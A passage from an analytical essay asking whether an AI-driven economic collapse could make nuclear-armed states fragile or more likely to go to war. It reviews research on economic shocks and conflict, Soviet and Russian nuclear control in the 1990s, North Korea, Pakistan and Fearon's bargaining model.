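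"Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict" studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999 and counted a country as being in conflict in any year when fighting between the government and an armed group killed at least 25 people. By that standard, 27 percent of country-years had a conflict. It estimated that a drop of 5 percentage points in economic growth raised the chance of conflict the next year by more than 12 percentage points, nearly half the average risk.

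That is a very large effect, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 percent range of about 2 to 24 percentage points. Rainfall also predicted growth rather weakly, which makes this kind of estimate less reliable. When the researchers compared growth and conflict directly, without using rainfall, they found no statistically significant relationship. They suspect that errors in African income statistics hid a relationship, but they admit that some of their own results cast doubt on this.

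Ciccone (2011), in a comment also called *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, objected to the earlier paper's measure of a rainfall shock, which was the change in rainfall from one year to the next. Suppose a country gets 1,300 millimetres of rain in one year and 1,000 in the next. If 1,000 millimetres is normal there, the 23 percent fall reflects an unusually wet first year rather than a drought in the second.

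When Ciccone used each year's rainfall instead, he found that conflict was more likely two years after heavy rain. It was not significantly more likely after dry years, though it should have been if drought was causing the wars. He then extended the data to 2009 and found no robust link between rainfall and civil conflict.

*Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel and Satyanath, 2011) replied that the original finding holds when rainfall levels are used to predict growth. It added that the relationship between rainfall and growth was weaker after 2000. If so, the newer data are a poor test of whether income affects war, because rainfall no longer changes incomes enough.

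A link between income and civil war in Africa remains plausible, but the dispute makes it much less certain than the 12-point estimate suggests. There is also little reason to apply that estimate elsewhere. Miguel and colleagues say their method is inappropriate for other regions, where weather has less influence on growth.

### The evidence from export prices

World commodity prices provide another test, which covers more of the world. If the price of coffee falls, a coffee-growing country becomes poorer for reasons that usually have nothing to do with its politics. The published version of *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) found that such price shocks had no effect on the outbreak of conflict, even large shocks in high-risk countries. Rising prices seemed to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly.

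Their study covered 65 commodities between 1957 and 2007. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Conflict*, a lecture on the work, Bazzi (2014) reported that price shocks had no systematically different effect in countries that were poorer, less equal, less democratic or more ethnically polarised. He also warned that failing to find an effect is not evidence that there is none.

*Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone 2025) uses the same data on 118 low- and middle-income countries but reaches a different conclusion about farm goods. Bazzi and Blattman mostly let each commodity's weight in a country's price index vary with that country's exports. Ciccone argues that this mixes changes in export quantities with changes in prices. For example, political trouble can disrupt coffee exports before a war begins, so the index may change because of the approaching war.

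Using fixed weights, he found that when farm export prices rose by about a fifth over three years, the yearly risk of a new civil war fell by roughly 30 percent. The risk was only about 2 percent to begin with, so it fell by about half a percentage point. The effect was larger in sub-Saharan Africa. He counted only wars that killed at least 1,000 people in a year, which makes the result more relevant to state fragility than one that includes very small conflicts.

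The weights may not explain the whole disagreement. In his lecture, Bazzi lists fixed 1980 weights among the alternatives he and Blattman tried, and says none changed the overall picture. The two studies also group commodities and scale price shocks differently. Ciccone's result is good evidence that farm incomes affect the outbreak of civil war, but it depends on technical choices that other researchers haven't settled.

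The effect of price changes on conflict also depends on the commodity. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) combined the results of 46 natural experiments, meaning studies of price changes that local conflicts are unlikely to have caused, and found no average effect across all commodities. Higher farm prices reduced conflict and higher oil prices increased it, which would explain the lack of an average effect. Farming employs many people, so higher prices give potential fighters better work. Higher oil prices create few jobs but raise the value of what rebels could capture.

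The main estimate for farm goods implies that a 190 percent rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 cut attacks in the coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 percent. Allowing the true effect to differ from one study to another shrank the farm estimate by more than half, and it was no longer statistically significant. The oil estimate stayed the same.

An AI boom resembles an oil boom in this respect. It can produce large profits with few workers, and if it also destroys jobs elsewhere, it combines the effects of rising oil prices and falling coffee prices. The analogy is weaker for looting, because a militia can tap a pipeline and sell the oil but cannot use a data centre without electricity, spare parts and engineers. It works better for a struggle over the state, since whoever controls the government can still tax the profits.

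Hardship can also lead to violence that doesn't threaten the state. *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa* reports that higher food prices reduced fighting over territory in food-growing areas, but increased violent attempts to take other people's crops and goods. Higher prices made people who buy their food poorer and made food more valuable to steal. Workers who lose their wages to AI are in a similar position to those buyers, so the result could be a crime wave that strains the police rather than a civil war.

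### What predicts instability

The studies so far examine whether a fall in income makes conflict more likely. Another approach is to look at which countries become unstable and whether economic trouble helps predict it. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) identified 141 episodes of instability around the world between 1955 and 2003. These included civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people, mass killings by governments, and "adverse regime changes", which cover the overthrow of democracy, revolution and the collapse of central authority.

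About half of the episodes involved more than one kind of event. Of the rest, 44 involved only adverse regime change and 25 involved only civil war. A country can therefore lose its political system without much fighting, and many governments survive civil wars.

The researchers compared each country two years before its crisis with countries in the same region that stayed stable. Their model used only four variables and distinguished the two groups with more than 80 percent accuracy. The type of political regime was the best predictor, ahead of economic conditions. Partial democracies with bitterly divided factions were at particular risk. Infant mortality was another of the four variables, so poverty still mattered, but the model achieved this accuracy without data on whether a country had just been through a recession.

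Instability is rare, so a model that is right 80 percent of the time would still give mostly false warnings. Episodes began in only 1.9 percent of the country-years. In 1,000 country-years, the model would correctly flag about 15 of the 19 that were heading for instability, but it would also flag about 196 of the 981 that were not, so only around 7 percent of its warnings would come true.

Goldstone and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that elites matter more than resources. They argue that a united, competent government can defeat any insurgency, because almost every state has far more military power than its potential rebels. In their view, rebels win when quarrels among elites have already paralysed the government. If they are right, the danger in an AI-driven collapse would come less from the unemployed than from ministers, generals and business owners who disagree about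 who should bear the losses.

However, *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's predictions worked best between 1995 and 2004, the period its creators had used to test it, and relatively poorly afterwards. The paper concludes that the causes of instability change over time. This is a reason to be cautious about any forecast for an AI-driven collapse, including a reassuring one, since no such collapse has happened before.

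### Protests and extreme parties

Evidence about unrest and elections comes mostly from richer countries. Ponticelli and Voth's *Austerity and Anarchy* (2020) examines budget cuts in Europe from 1919 to 2008 and counts demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions. Countries averaged fewer than 1.5 such incidents in years when their governments increased spending, and more than 3 in years when they cut it by at least 5 percent of national output.

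Recessions cause both budget cuts and anger, so the researchers checked whether weak growth explained the link between cuts and unrest. They concluded that it was not the main reason. They also found that countries with stronger limits on executive power had less unrest after cuts. These findings are still correlations, since governments don't choose their budgets at random.

In the earlier example, a one-fifth fall in US wages adds about 4 percent of output to the deficit. A government that borrowed the money wouldn't have to cut anything. One that couldn't borrow might have to cut spending by the whole amount, which would be close to the largest cuts in the European data. So a collapse is more likely to cause unrest in countries that can't borrow, which are also the countries least able to keep paying their police.

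Far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30 percent on average after financial crises, according to *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016), which examined more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. A party with 10 percent of the vote would typically rise to 13 percent. Governing majorities also shrank and parliaments became more divided, which made it harder to pass the measures that might have ended the crisis.

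They found no similar shift after ordinary recessions, or after severe slumps that didn't begin in the financial system. One explanation they consider is that voters blame bankers and politicians for a financial crisis, but may excuse a government for a slump with other causes. A crash in AI investment, followed by a rescue of the lenders, would resemble the crises in their study. A collapse caused by job losses is harder to classify. It wouldn't start in the banks, but the public would have an obvious group to blame, the few people getting richer from the technology that had put others out of work.

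Research on earlier automation suggests that people react politically when machines replace them. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) studied the Captain Swing riots, in which English farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and found more riots in parishes that had adopted the machines. To test whether the machines were a cause, it used differences in soil that made them more useful in some parishes than in others. Workers rioted less where they could find other jobs, so AI's effect on unrest, like its effect on demand, may depend on whether displaced workers find new work.

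In modern Europe, people have mostly reacted by voting. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found that voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 were more likely to support radical-right parties if their backgrounds made them more vulnerable to replacement by robots. But robots displaced workers gradually in those years, while most of the economy kept running, so we can't infer from this how people would vote, or whether they would riot, if AI displaced a fifth of the workforce in a few years.

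### Which countries, and which kind of trouble

Most of the civil-war evidence comes from poor countries that depend on farming, while most nuclear-armed states are richer or have powerful security forces. Even in the broader set of studies that Blair and colleagues combined, the countries were on average 40 percent as wealthy as the world as a whole and two-thirds more prone to conflict. The United States, Britain, France and Israel are much richer than those countries. China, Russia and North Korea have large forces for suppressing dissent and would probably pay them before anyone else.

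Political institutions may matter even more than wealth. In *The Logic of Political Violence*, Besley and Persson found that economic shocks were associated with violence only where institutions were not "cohesive", that is, where whoever holds power can keep most of the benefits for themselves. In the simplified model above, the loser of a fight gets nothing. But a group that loses power has far less reason to take up arms if it keeps its income and can win the next election.

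Miguel and colleagues, by contrast, found that growth shocks affected democratic and undemocratic African countries about equally. The two findings may be compatible, because only 15 percent of the country-years in the African study counted as democratic, and the researchers suspected that even those democracies were too weak to absorb a shock. This suggests that elections alone don't protect a country, and that its government also has to be able to help people in a crisis and keep its promises to opponents.

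India and Pakistan are more like the countries in the civil-war studies. Roughly two-fifths of workers in each country work in farming, and both governments have fought insurgents for decades. But neither has lost control of its army in the process, so a conflict that kills 25 people a year, or even 1,000, doesn't mean that a nuclear-armed state is about to fail. The rainfall results would also be a poor guide to Pakistan because farmers there irrigate most of the cropland.

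These studies mainly measure the effects of droughts, price swings and recessions, and none tests an economic collapse as severe as the one in link 1. Perhaps a government can survive several bad years but fall once it can no longer pay its soldiers, in which case the studies would understate the danger. Bazzi and Blattman found no sign that larger price shocks had different effects, but even a large fall in export prices is a much smaller shock than the loss of a fifth of a country's wages.

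Link 3 mainly requires a government able and willing to fight another state, though, rather than a civil war. The government needs an army that still obeys orders and isn't tied down by rebels at home, and leaders with a reason to use it. Protests can frighten a government without disarming it, and an election or a coup can put more aggressive leaders in charge of an intact army. The evidence on unrest and extreme parties is therefore more useful to the argument than the much larger literature on civil war. It also comes from countries more like most of the nuclear-armed states. But the changes it shows are fairly modest, and a party whose vote share rises from 10 to 13 percent doesn't usually gain control of the armed forces.

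Civil war and state failure could also lead to an international war if neighbours intervened or tried to seize territory while the government was too weak to resist. If the failing state had nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union did when it broke up in 1991, other governments would also worry about who controlled them. A nuclear-armed state would have to come much closer to complete breakdown for this to happen, and we can't estimate how likely that is from the studies of droughts, prices and elections.

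## Nuclear-armed states that have been through economic collapse

The most direct test of the argument is the record of nuclear-armed states whose economies collapsed. The only full-scale example is the Soviet Union and its successor, Russia, in the 1990s. North Korea had a famine in the same decade while it was working towards a bomb, and Pakistan has had several financial crises since it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. None of these crises led to nuclear use, but control of the Soviet weapons weakened more than once.

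### The fall in Soviet and Russian output

Russia's output fell by 40 percent between 1991 and 1997, according to the IMF economist Dolinskaya (2002). Ukraine's fell by 58 percent over six years. By comparison, American output fell by somewhat more than a quarter in the Great Depression. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2001) argues that official figures exaggerate the post-communist decline, because both the communist statistics and the later ones were deeply flawed.

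The Russian government certainly became poorer, though. Its revenue fell from about 44 percent of output in 1992 to 28 percent in 1997. That would be a loss of more than a third even if output had held steady. On the official output figures, real revenue fell by more than half. By comparison, a one-fifth fall in American wages would reduce US government revenue by about 13 percent.

Soviet control of nuclear weapons began to weaken before most of the economic collapse. In January 1990, when output had barely started to fall, nationalists in Azerbaijan reportedly tried to seize nuclear weapons near Baku. Nikolai Sokov, then at the Soviet foreign ministry, describes the episode in a chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais's *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013). A participant told him that a crowd had blocked the runway as bombers prepared to fly the weapons to Russia, and that the lead crew fired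 its cannon into the concrete to clear the way. Sokov admits that the evidence is sketchy. But the scare led Moscow to withdraw its tactical weapons, which have a shorter range and are meant for the battlefield, from most of the Soviet republics over the following year.

### Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase

In August 1991 the head of the KGB, the defence minister and other senior officials tried to take power from President Mikhail Gorbachev and stop the Soviet Union from breaking up. Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. Nine officers had travelled with him to operate his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal through which he could authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

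Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, reconstructs what happened next from testimony that Russian prosecutors collected. At 4.32 pm on 18 August, the three officers on duty lost every outside line except a radio telephone to the local exchange, where staff told them there had been a breakdown. A general who had joined the plot then told the senior officer that the lines would stay down for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew about it. The rest of the team were staying at a nearby resort without a radio, television or telephone. They found out about the coup the next morning, when a border guard gave them a transistor radio.

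That day the General Staff in Moscow recalled the whole team. They flew back in the president's plane with the briefcase, which was now useless because its memory was blank. Gorbachev regained control on 21 August, about 73 hours after losing it.

Experts disagree about who could have ordered a launch in the meantime. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff both supported the coup, and each had his own briefcase. Sokov argues that these became fully functional once the president's had been out of contact for long enough. Either man could then have raised the alert level and, if the early-warning system reported an attack, ordered a launch. Tsypkin writes that operators in Moscow switched both briefcases off. He also cites reports that the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to block the plotters' orders. But he accepts that the General Staff could have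 retaliated against an attack without the president's permission.

Sokov's evidence that somebody used the system is that Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert for several hours on 19 August. A submarine commander later said that the Northern Fleet's missile submarines were ready to fire from the pier. An airman based near Khabarovsk recalled crews loading nuclear weapons onto his regiment's aircraft. If he is right, the order bypassed the head of the air force, who openly opposed the coup. But the airman's account is weak evidence because it comes from a blog post published twenty years later.

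On either account, the plotters probably couldn't have started a nuclear war at will. The greater danger was a false warning of attack, because it would have reached nervous men who feared Western interference while the president couldn't overrule them. In Moscow on 2 September, Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about control of the weapons and, according to the National Security Archive (2021), was not reassured by the answer.

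### The weapons left outside Russia

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were in four countries. Ukraine had about 1,500, Kazakhstan about 1,300 and Belarus about 80, and the rest were in Russia. Russian President Boris Yeltsin had the authority to launch them, but the officers guarding them could in effect choose which government to obey.

Ukraine came closest to keeping its share of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Early in 1992 its president, Leonid Kravchuk, temporarily halted the return of tactical weapons to Russia and put the strategic forces in Ukraine under Ukraine's defence ministry. In May the guards at two nuclear storage sites swore allegiance to Ukraine, which gave it physical possession of some warheads but not the codes to arm them. Sokov reports that Ukrainian military experts had already studied whether the weapons could deter Russia.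 They found that Moscow was too close for the long-range missiles to hit, and advised against a nuclear force because the country couldn't afford the industry to maintain one.

Economic collapse therefore helped to limit the number of nuclear-armed states. Ukraine needed Western money and recognition more than it needed missiles it couldn't aim at its most likely enemy, and the United States made clear that good relations depended on giving them up. Russia had taken back all the warheads by 1996.

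For several months in 1992 it was also unclear who commanded the armed forces. The former Soviet republics had set up a joint command that answered to four heads of state on nuclear matters, which Sokov says meant it answered to no one. Military spending ran 60 to 65 percent over budget in the first quarter, and assemblies of officers began making political demands. Russia created its own defence ministry in May and had largely restored control over the weapons by the end of the year, but economic output kept falling for another four years. The worst failures of command therefore came from the breakup of the state and ended before the economy reached its lowest point.

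### Unpaid guards and stolen uranium

The shortage of money did more damage to the security of nuclear materials. In 1992, inflation of an estimated 2,200 percent made the salary of Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a nuclear fuel plant near Moscow, almost worthless. He had read that weapons-grade uranium could sell for a high price, and over five months he stole about 1.5 kilograms of it, 50 to 70 grams at a time. Each theft was within the losses the plant's accounts allowed for, and the gates had no radiation detectors. Police found the uranium by chance when they arrested three of his friends on another matter and searched him too. Smirnov had no buyer, and a simple bomb would have required more than ten times as much uranium, but the plant hadn't noticed any was missing.

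Russia's economy had just begun to grow again in 1997, according to the IMF's *Russia* (1999), but a new crisis forced Yeltsin to default on much of the government's debt in August 1998. Matthew Bunn of Harvard's Belfer Center collected reports of what followed at nuclear sites. Guards left their posts to look for food. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow kept 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for several bombs, in an unguarded building because it couldn't afford a guard's salary of $200 a month. At some sites, alarms and cameras stopped working after the electricity company cut off the power over unpaid bills. About 47,000 nuclear workers protested over their wages.

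Bunn set out to collect horror stories, so his list doesn't describe a typical site. But the general in charge of guarding Russia's warheads admitted in October that even his own troops had received no pay since their July wages. A month earlier, five soldiers from his directorate had killed a guard at the Novaya Zemlya test site, taken hostages and tried to hijack an aircraft.

Luongo and Bunn, in *A Nuclear Crisis In Russia*, warned that six years of improvements in nuclear security could unravel. Russia's economy began to recover in 1999, so it is unknown how long hungry guards would have stayed at their posts. Sokov finds no credible evidence that any warhead went missing in the 1990s. But he notes that officials apparently didn't check their records against the actual weapons until 1996, so for several years they might not have known if one was missing.

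### Early warning and the Norwegian rocket

Russia also let its early-warning system decay. It had eight or nine working satellites until 1996 but only four by the beginning of 2001 (Podvig 2003, *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*). A fire at a control centre that May left it with no satellite warning for almost four months. Its radar at Skrunda, in newly independent Latvia, had already closed in 1998, leaving a gap over the North Atlantic that no neighbouring radar covered (Podvig 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*).

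Podvig argues that a failing early-warning system would not make a mistaken launch more likely, because commanders would trust it less as it got worse. Soviet commanders never relied on the system's warnings to fire before enemy missiles landed. They expected hours or days of rising tension before any nuclear war, which would give them time to put their forces on alert, and they planned to retaliate with whatever survived.

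That is a good reason not to worry much about a sudden alarm in peacetime. It is less reassuring in a crisis, because a government that can't see whether an attack is coming may doubt that it could retaliate after being hit, and feel pressure to fire early.

The best-known alarm of the decade came before most of this decay, on 25 January 1995, when American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from the coast of Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia, but the message apparently never reached the radar operators, and the rocket's path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Russian planners thought the United States might begin an attack with a single missile that exploded at high altitude and blinded their radars. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

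Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares widely differing accounts of the danger. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Sokov writes that the alarm reached the nuclear briefcase automatically but ended within minutes, and that it reportedly never reached the launch crews. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, and finds it plausible that officials staged the scene with the briefcase a day later, when Russia's war in Chechnya was making its army look weak. According to PONARS Eurasia, the Russian military insisted that the system had stopped the alarm exactly as it should.

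Podvig and Sokov know the Russian system better than most alarmed commentators, and nobody has produced evidence that Yeltsin came close to ordering a launch. The incident is also poor evidence that economic collapse leads to nuclear war. Its immediate cause was a lost message, and Russia still had its full set of satellites, which could detect launches only from American territory in any case.

### What the Nunn-Lugar programme paid for

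At the end of 1991 the US Congress began paying to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, through a programme named after Nunn and his fellow senator Richard Lugar. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), by May 2013 the programme had deactivated 7,616 of 13,300 warheads and eliminated 926 of 1,473 intercontinental missiles, 33 of 48 missile submarines and 155 of 233 bombers. It had also improved security at 24 warhead storage sites and paid for 616 train shipments of nuclear weapons.

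Other American agencies worked alongside it. The Energy Department improved security for nuclear materials and helped Russia close the reactors that made its plutonium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States also helped weapons scientists find other work. American power stations bought reactor fuel made from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, and for years this fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity, Russia Matters reports. The whole effort was cheap by military standards, with the Obama administration requesting about $880 million for 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

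Nunn-Lugar funding doesn't explain why Russia regained control of its weapons in 1992, because little of the money had arrived by then. The program helped more in the following years, when it reduced the number of weapons and sites that a poor government had to guard. The events of 1998 showed its limits, because Americans could install alarms but Russia still had to pay for the electricity to run them.

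Russia fought no major external war in the years after the collapse. It fought in Chechnya, inside its own borders, and its troops took part in smaller conflicts in Moldova, Georgia and Tajikistan. Its invasions of Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 came after its economy had recovered. Resentment about the 1990s may have contributed to these invasions, but their timing doesn't fit the idea that economic desperation drives states to war.

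### North Korea's famine

North Korea lost its cheap Soviet oil in the early 1990s, and floods ruined its harvests in 1995 and 1996. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy shrank every year from 1990 to 1998, by about 30 percent in all. Estimates of famine deaths range from a few hundred thousand to more than 2 million, in a country of about 22 million people.

North Korea's government stayed in power, partly by feeding the army before everyone else, and it kept its nuclear programme. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. It later worked secretly on enriching uranium, and in 2006 it tested its first bomb. Even a collapse that starved a large part of the population didn't make the state fragile in the sense link 2 requires, because the rulers kept the loyalty of their soldiers.

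North Korea had armed clashes with South Korea, including a commando landing from a submarine in 1996 and a naval battle in 1999, but they did not lead to war. War came closest in 1994, before the worst of the famine, when the United States considered bombing the North's main nuclear site because it feared the nuclear programme, not because of hunger. American intelligence thought the North might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but the North had not tested any, so we can learn little from its famine about how a starving government would handle an arsenal. Sokov expects that if the regime fell and a market economy replaced it, nuclear materials there would be as exposed to theft as they were in Russia.

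### Pakistan's financial and political crises

Pakistan's crises have been much milder, but one came shortly before a war. After Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, foreign governments imposed sanctions. Pakistan froze foreign-currency bank accounts and came close to default, although its economy kept growing slowly. The following spring its soldiers occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India fought to recover them until July, and about a thousand people died. In October the Pakistani army overthrew the government.

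Kargil is the only case here in which two nuclear-armed states fought soon after one of them had an economic crisis, and there is little sign that the crisis caused the fighting. India and Pakistan had already fought over Kashmir twice, and the Pakistani generals who planned the operation wanted to improve their position there. Pakistan's need for foreign loans may even have helped the United States persuade it to withdraw.

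A later crisis was worse for ordinary Pakistanis. Early in 2023 the country's foreign reserves fell to about $3 billion, less than a month of imports, and inflation reached 38 percent in May. Supporters of Imran Khan, whom parliament had removed as prime minister the year before, attacked army buildings after his arrest. The army kept control of the nuclear weapons, and no war followed. India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May 2025, but Pakistan's finances were recovering by then.

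Pakistan's army has outlasted every change of government, and Bruno Tertrais writes in the Sokolski and Tertrais volume that few doubt it would have the final say over nuclear use. This protects the arsenal from political trouble as long as the army stays united. Sokolski reports that experts worry more about a split within the army. In Pakistan's worst known failure of control, the engineer A. Q. Khan's network sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The sales began years before the 1998 crisis.

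### Drawing an inference from so few cases

Three countries are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each crisis of this kind had a 10 percent chance of ending in nuclear use, all three countries would still avoid it 73 percent of the time. If the chance were 50 percent, they would all avoid it only one time in eight. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that collapse doesn't usually lead to nuclear war, but almost no evidence against the modest claim that collapse raises the risk.

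Adding China to the list would make it less reassuring. China's output fell by about a tenth in 1967 and 1968, during the Cultural Revolution. Rival factions divided its nuclear weapons programme, and a regional party leader apparently threatened to seize the test site. In 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border. But political turmoil had caused both the fall in output and the disorder in the nuclear programme, and China's quarrel with Moscow began before either.

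Russia's collapse also came when its relations with the United States were unusually good. According to the National Security Archive (2016), the United States supported Gorbachev throughout 1991 because it feared a violent breakup that one official called "Yugoslavia with nuclear weapons". By 1995 neither government expected the other to attack, so it was easier to treat an unidentified rocket as a mistake. The timing was partly luck, but economic weakness was also one of Gorbachev's reasons for seeking better relations. Improving relations requires a willing rival, though, and relations between Russia and the West have been far worse since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

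Sokov doubts that outside help would work as well again. In the early 1990s the United States was the dominant power and had plenty of money, so the new states had little choice but to consider its wishes. If another nuclear-armed state broke up today, several powers might back different factions.

An AI-driven shock could also hit the countries that would normally help. The United States could still afford to guard weapons, because $880 million is less than a thousandth of the $1.35 trillion that a one-fifth fall in wages would add to its deficit. But Congress might refuse to pay foreign guards while millions of Americans were losing their jobs. Rescuing a whole economy costs far more. In July 1998 international lenders promised Russia more than $22 billion, and it still defaulted a month later. The IMF lent Pakistan $7.6 billion in November 2008, at the height of the global financial crisis.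 At that time, however, the rich countries that finance the IMF could still borrow cheaply and expected their own economies to recover.

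## Whether economic crisis leads states into war with one another

Link 3 is the claim that state fragility or severe hardship makes war between states more likely. The crises in Russia, North Korea and Pakistan are too few to show whether this is true, but severe slumps in many countries without nuclear weapons also help to test it, as does political scientists' well-developed theory of why states fight.

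Hardship alone doesn't explain a war, because fighting usually makes a poor country poorer. A government that wants its neighbour's oil can trade for it, or threaten the neighbour and accept a share of the oil. Anyone who claims that economic collapse leads to war has to explain why the two governments wouldn't make a deal instead of fighting.

### Fearon's bargaining model

Fearon (1995) starts *Rationalist Explanations for War* from the puzzle of why states fight at all. War costs both sides something, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting would produce.

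In his example, two states have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each state on average ($50 minus $20), so both are better off with any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70.

To put this more generally, let the whole prize be worth 1. State A wins a war with probability *p*, and war costs the two states *a* and *b*. Both prefer peace if A's share, *x*, satisfies

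p − a < x < p + b

The width of this range is *a* + *b*, the combined cost of the war. These costs are measured relative to the value of the prize, so a war over something trivial has high costs even if few people die.

Fearon's result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their country's future, and that the two sides can divide what they are disputing. Most disputes meet the second condition because governments can add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. A bankrupt government has less money to offer, so a collapse could make some disputes harder to settle.

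### What a collapse changes

Suppose state A's economy collapses and war now costs it $10 instead of $20, because the unemployed are cheap to recruit and there is less trade to lose. War is now worth $40 to A instead of $30, so A may reject a settlement it used to accept. But its rival can still offer it $45, which would leave both better off than if they fought.

The cost of war could also rise. A government that pays high interest on its debts and doubts its soldiers' loyalty might put the cost at $35, which would make war worth only $15 to it. We can't tell from the model whether an economic collapse raises or lowers a country's cost of war.

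A collapse can also change each side's chance of winning a war. If A's chance of victory falls from 50 to 30 percent, war is worth $10 to A and $50 to its rival. If the rival had been receiving $40, it now has a reason to demand more. This is the "opportunism" in Kasirzadeh's scenario. It doesn't have to lead to war, because A can give up another $10 or so instead.

The danger is greater if the two sides disagree about how weak A has become. Suppose war would cost each side $20, and A believes it still has an even chance of winning while its rival is 95 percent sure of winning. A then wants at least $30 and the rival at least $75, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. Only a large disagreement rules out a deal in this way. At these costs, the two sides' estimates of their own chances must add up to more than 140 percent.

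A could try to fix this by saying that its army is still strong, but a government whose soldiers were about to desert would say the same. Fearon illustrates the problem with the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts and revealing its plans would have ruined those plans. A collapse could produce similar mistakes, since foreigners can see the queues outside a country's banks but not whether its troops will obey orders.

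Even when two states agree about their strength, they may not trust each other to keep a bargain. This commitment problem gives a declining state a reason to attack early. Suppose two states divide $100 a year for ten years. A war costs each of them $150 in total, and the winner takes all the remaining income. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning this year but only a 20 percent chance from next year on.

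If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 60 percent of $1,000, minus $150, or $450. Its rival can expect $250. Both would do better to stay at peace and divide the $1,000, with $600 for the declining state and $400 for its rival. But from next year, fighting will be worth only $30 to the declining state, so its rival will have no reason to leave it much more than that. Even if the declining state gets all of this year's $100, it can expect only about $130 from peace. It therefore attacks, even though its rival would willingly have promised it more.

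Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Concessions can raise the same fear if they make the next demand harder to resist. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it feared Stalin would then demand more, and the two countries went to war.

A collapse creates this problem only if the country's military power declines more slowly than its economy. Otherwise, the chance to attack will already have passed. Its rivals also have to escape the worst of the slump, because relative power may hardly change if every economy shrinks by a fifth. Powell (2006) finds that bargaining may break down when power shifts quickly and by a large amount, which makes an uneven collapse more dangerous than one that hits all countries equally. An AI-driven collapse could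 easily be uneven, because the countries that sell AI would collect profits while others lost wages.

Nuclear weapons greatly reduce the incentive to attack. Suppose that, in the last example, an attack also carries a 10 percent chance of nuclear retaliation that would cost the attacker $10,000. This adds $1,000 to the expected cost, so attacking would leave the declining state $550 worse off on average, instead of $450 better off. Nuclear deterrence may be one reason Russia didn't start a war to exploit its remaining strength as its army decayed throughout the 1990s.

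Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions, such as a commitment problem or a disagreement about strength, are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that the outbreak of any particular war is partly random. If so, even a perfect measure of a country's economic trouble would only help to estimate the risk of war.

### Leaders who want a distraction

Fearon's model treats each state as a single person who suffers the losses of war and collects the benefits. Real leaders can send other people to fight and keep the political benefits for themselves. The most familiar reason for thinking that economic misery leads to war is diversionary war, in which a leader starts a war or foreign crisis to draw attention away from trouble at home.

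In the $100 example, suppose fighting helps one leader stay in office, and that is worth $25 to the leader. War is then worth $55 to the leader instead of $30. The other state still wants at least $30, so their minimum demands total $85 and they can still agree. A settlement becomes impossible only when the political benefit exceeds $40, the combined cost of the war, because the minimum demands then add up to more than $100. A peaceful concession might also give the leader something to celebrate, which would make war less attractive.

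Jack Levy observed in *Domestic Politics and War* that historians give domestic trouble considerable attention as a cause of war, while most political scientists minimise it, and that none of the leading theories of war included it. In *The Diversionary Theory of War* (1989), he criticised the statistical work on the subject. Early studies had found little correlation between conflict at home and conflict abroad, but Levy thought they paid too little attention to which caused the other and to the conditions under which a leader would use foreign conflict to distract from trouble at home.

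Later tests have given mixed results. In *War Politics*, Hess and Orphanides (1995) studied the United States from 1953 to 1988. They found that the chance of the country starting or escalating a conflict was more than 60 percent in years when a first-term president faced re-election after a recession, compared with about 30 percent in other years. This appears to be strong evidence for diversion, but it covers only 36 years of one country's history, and most of the conflicts were far smaller than a major war.

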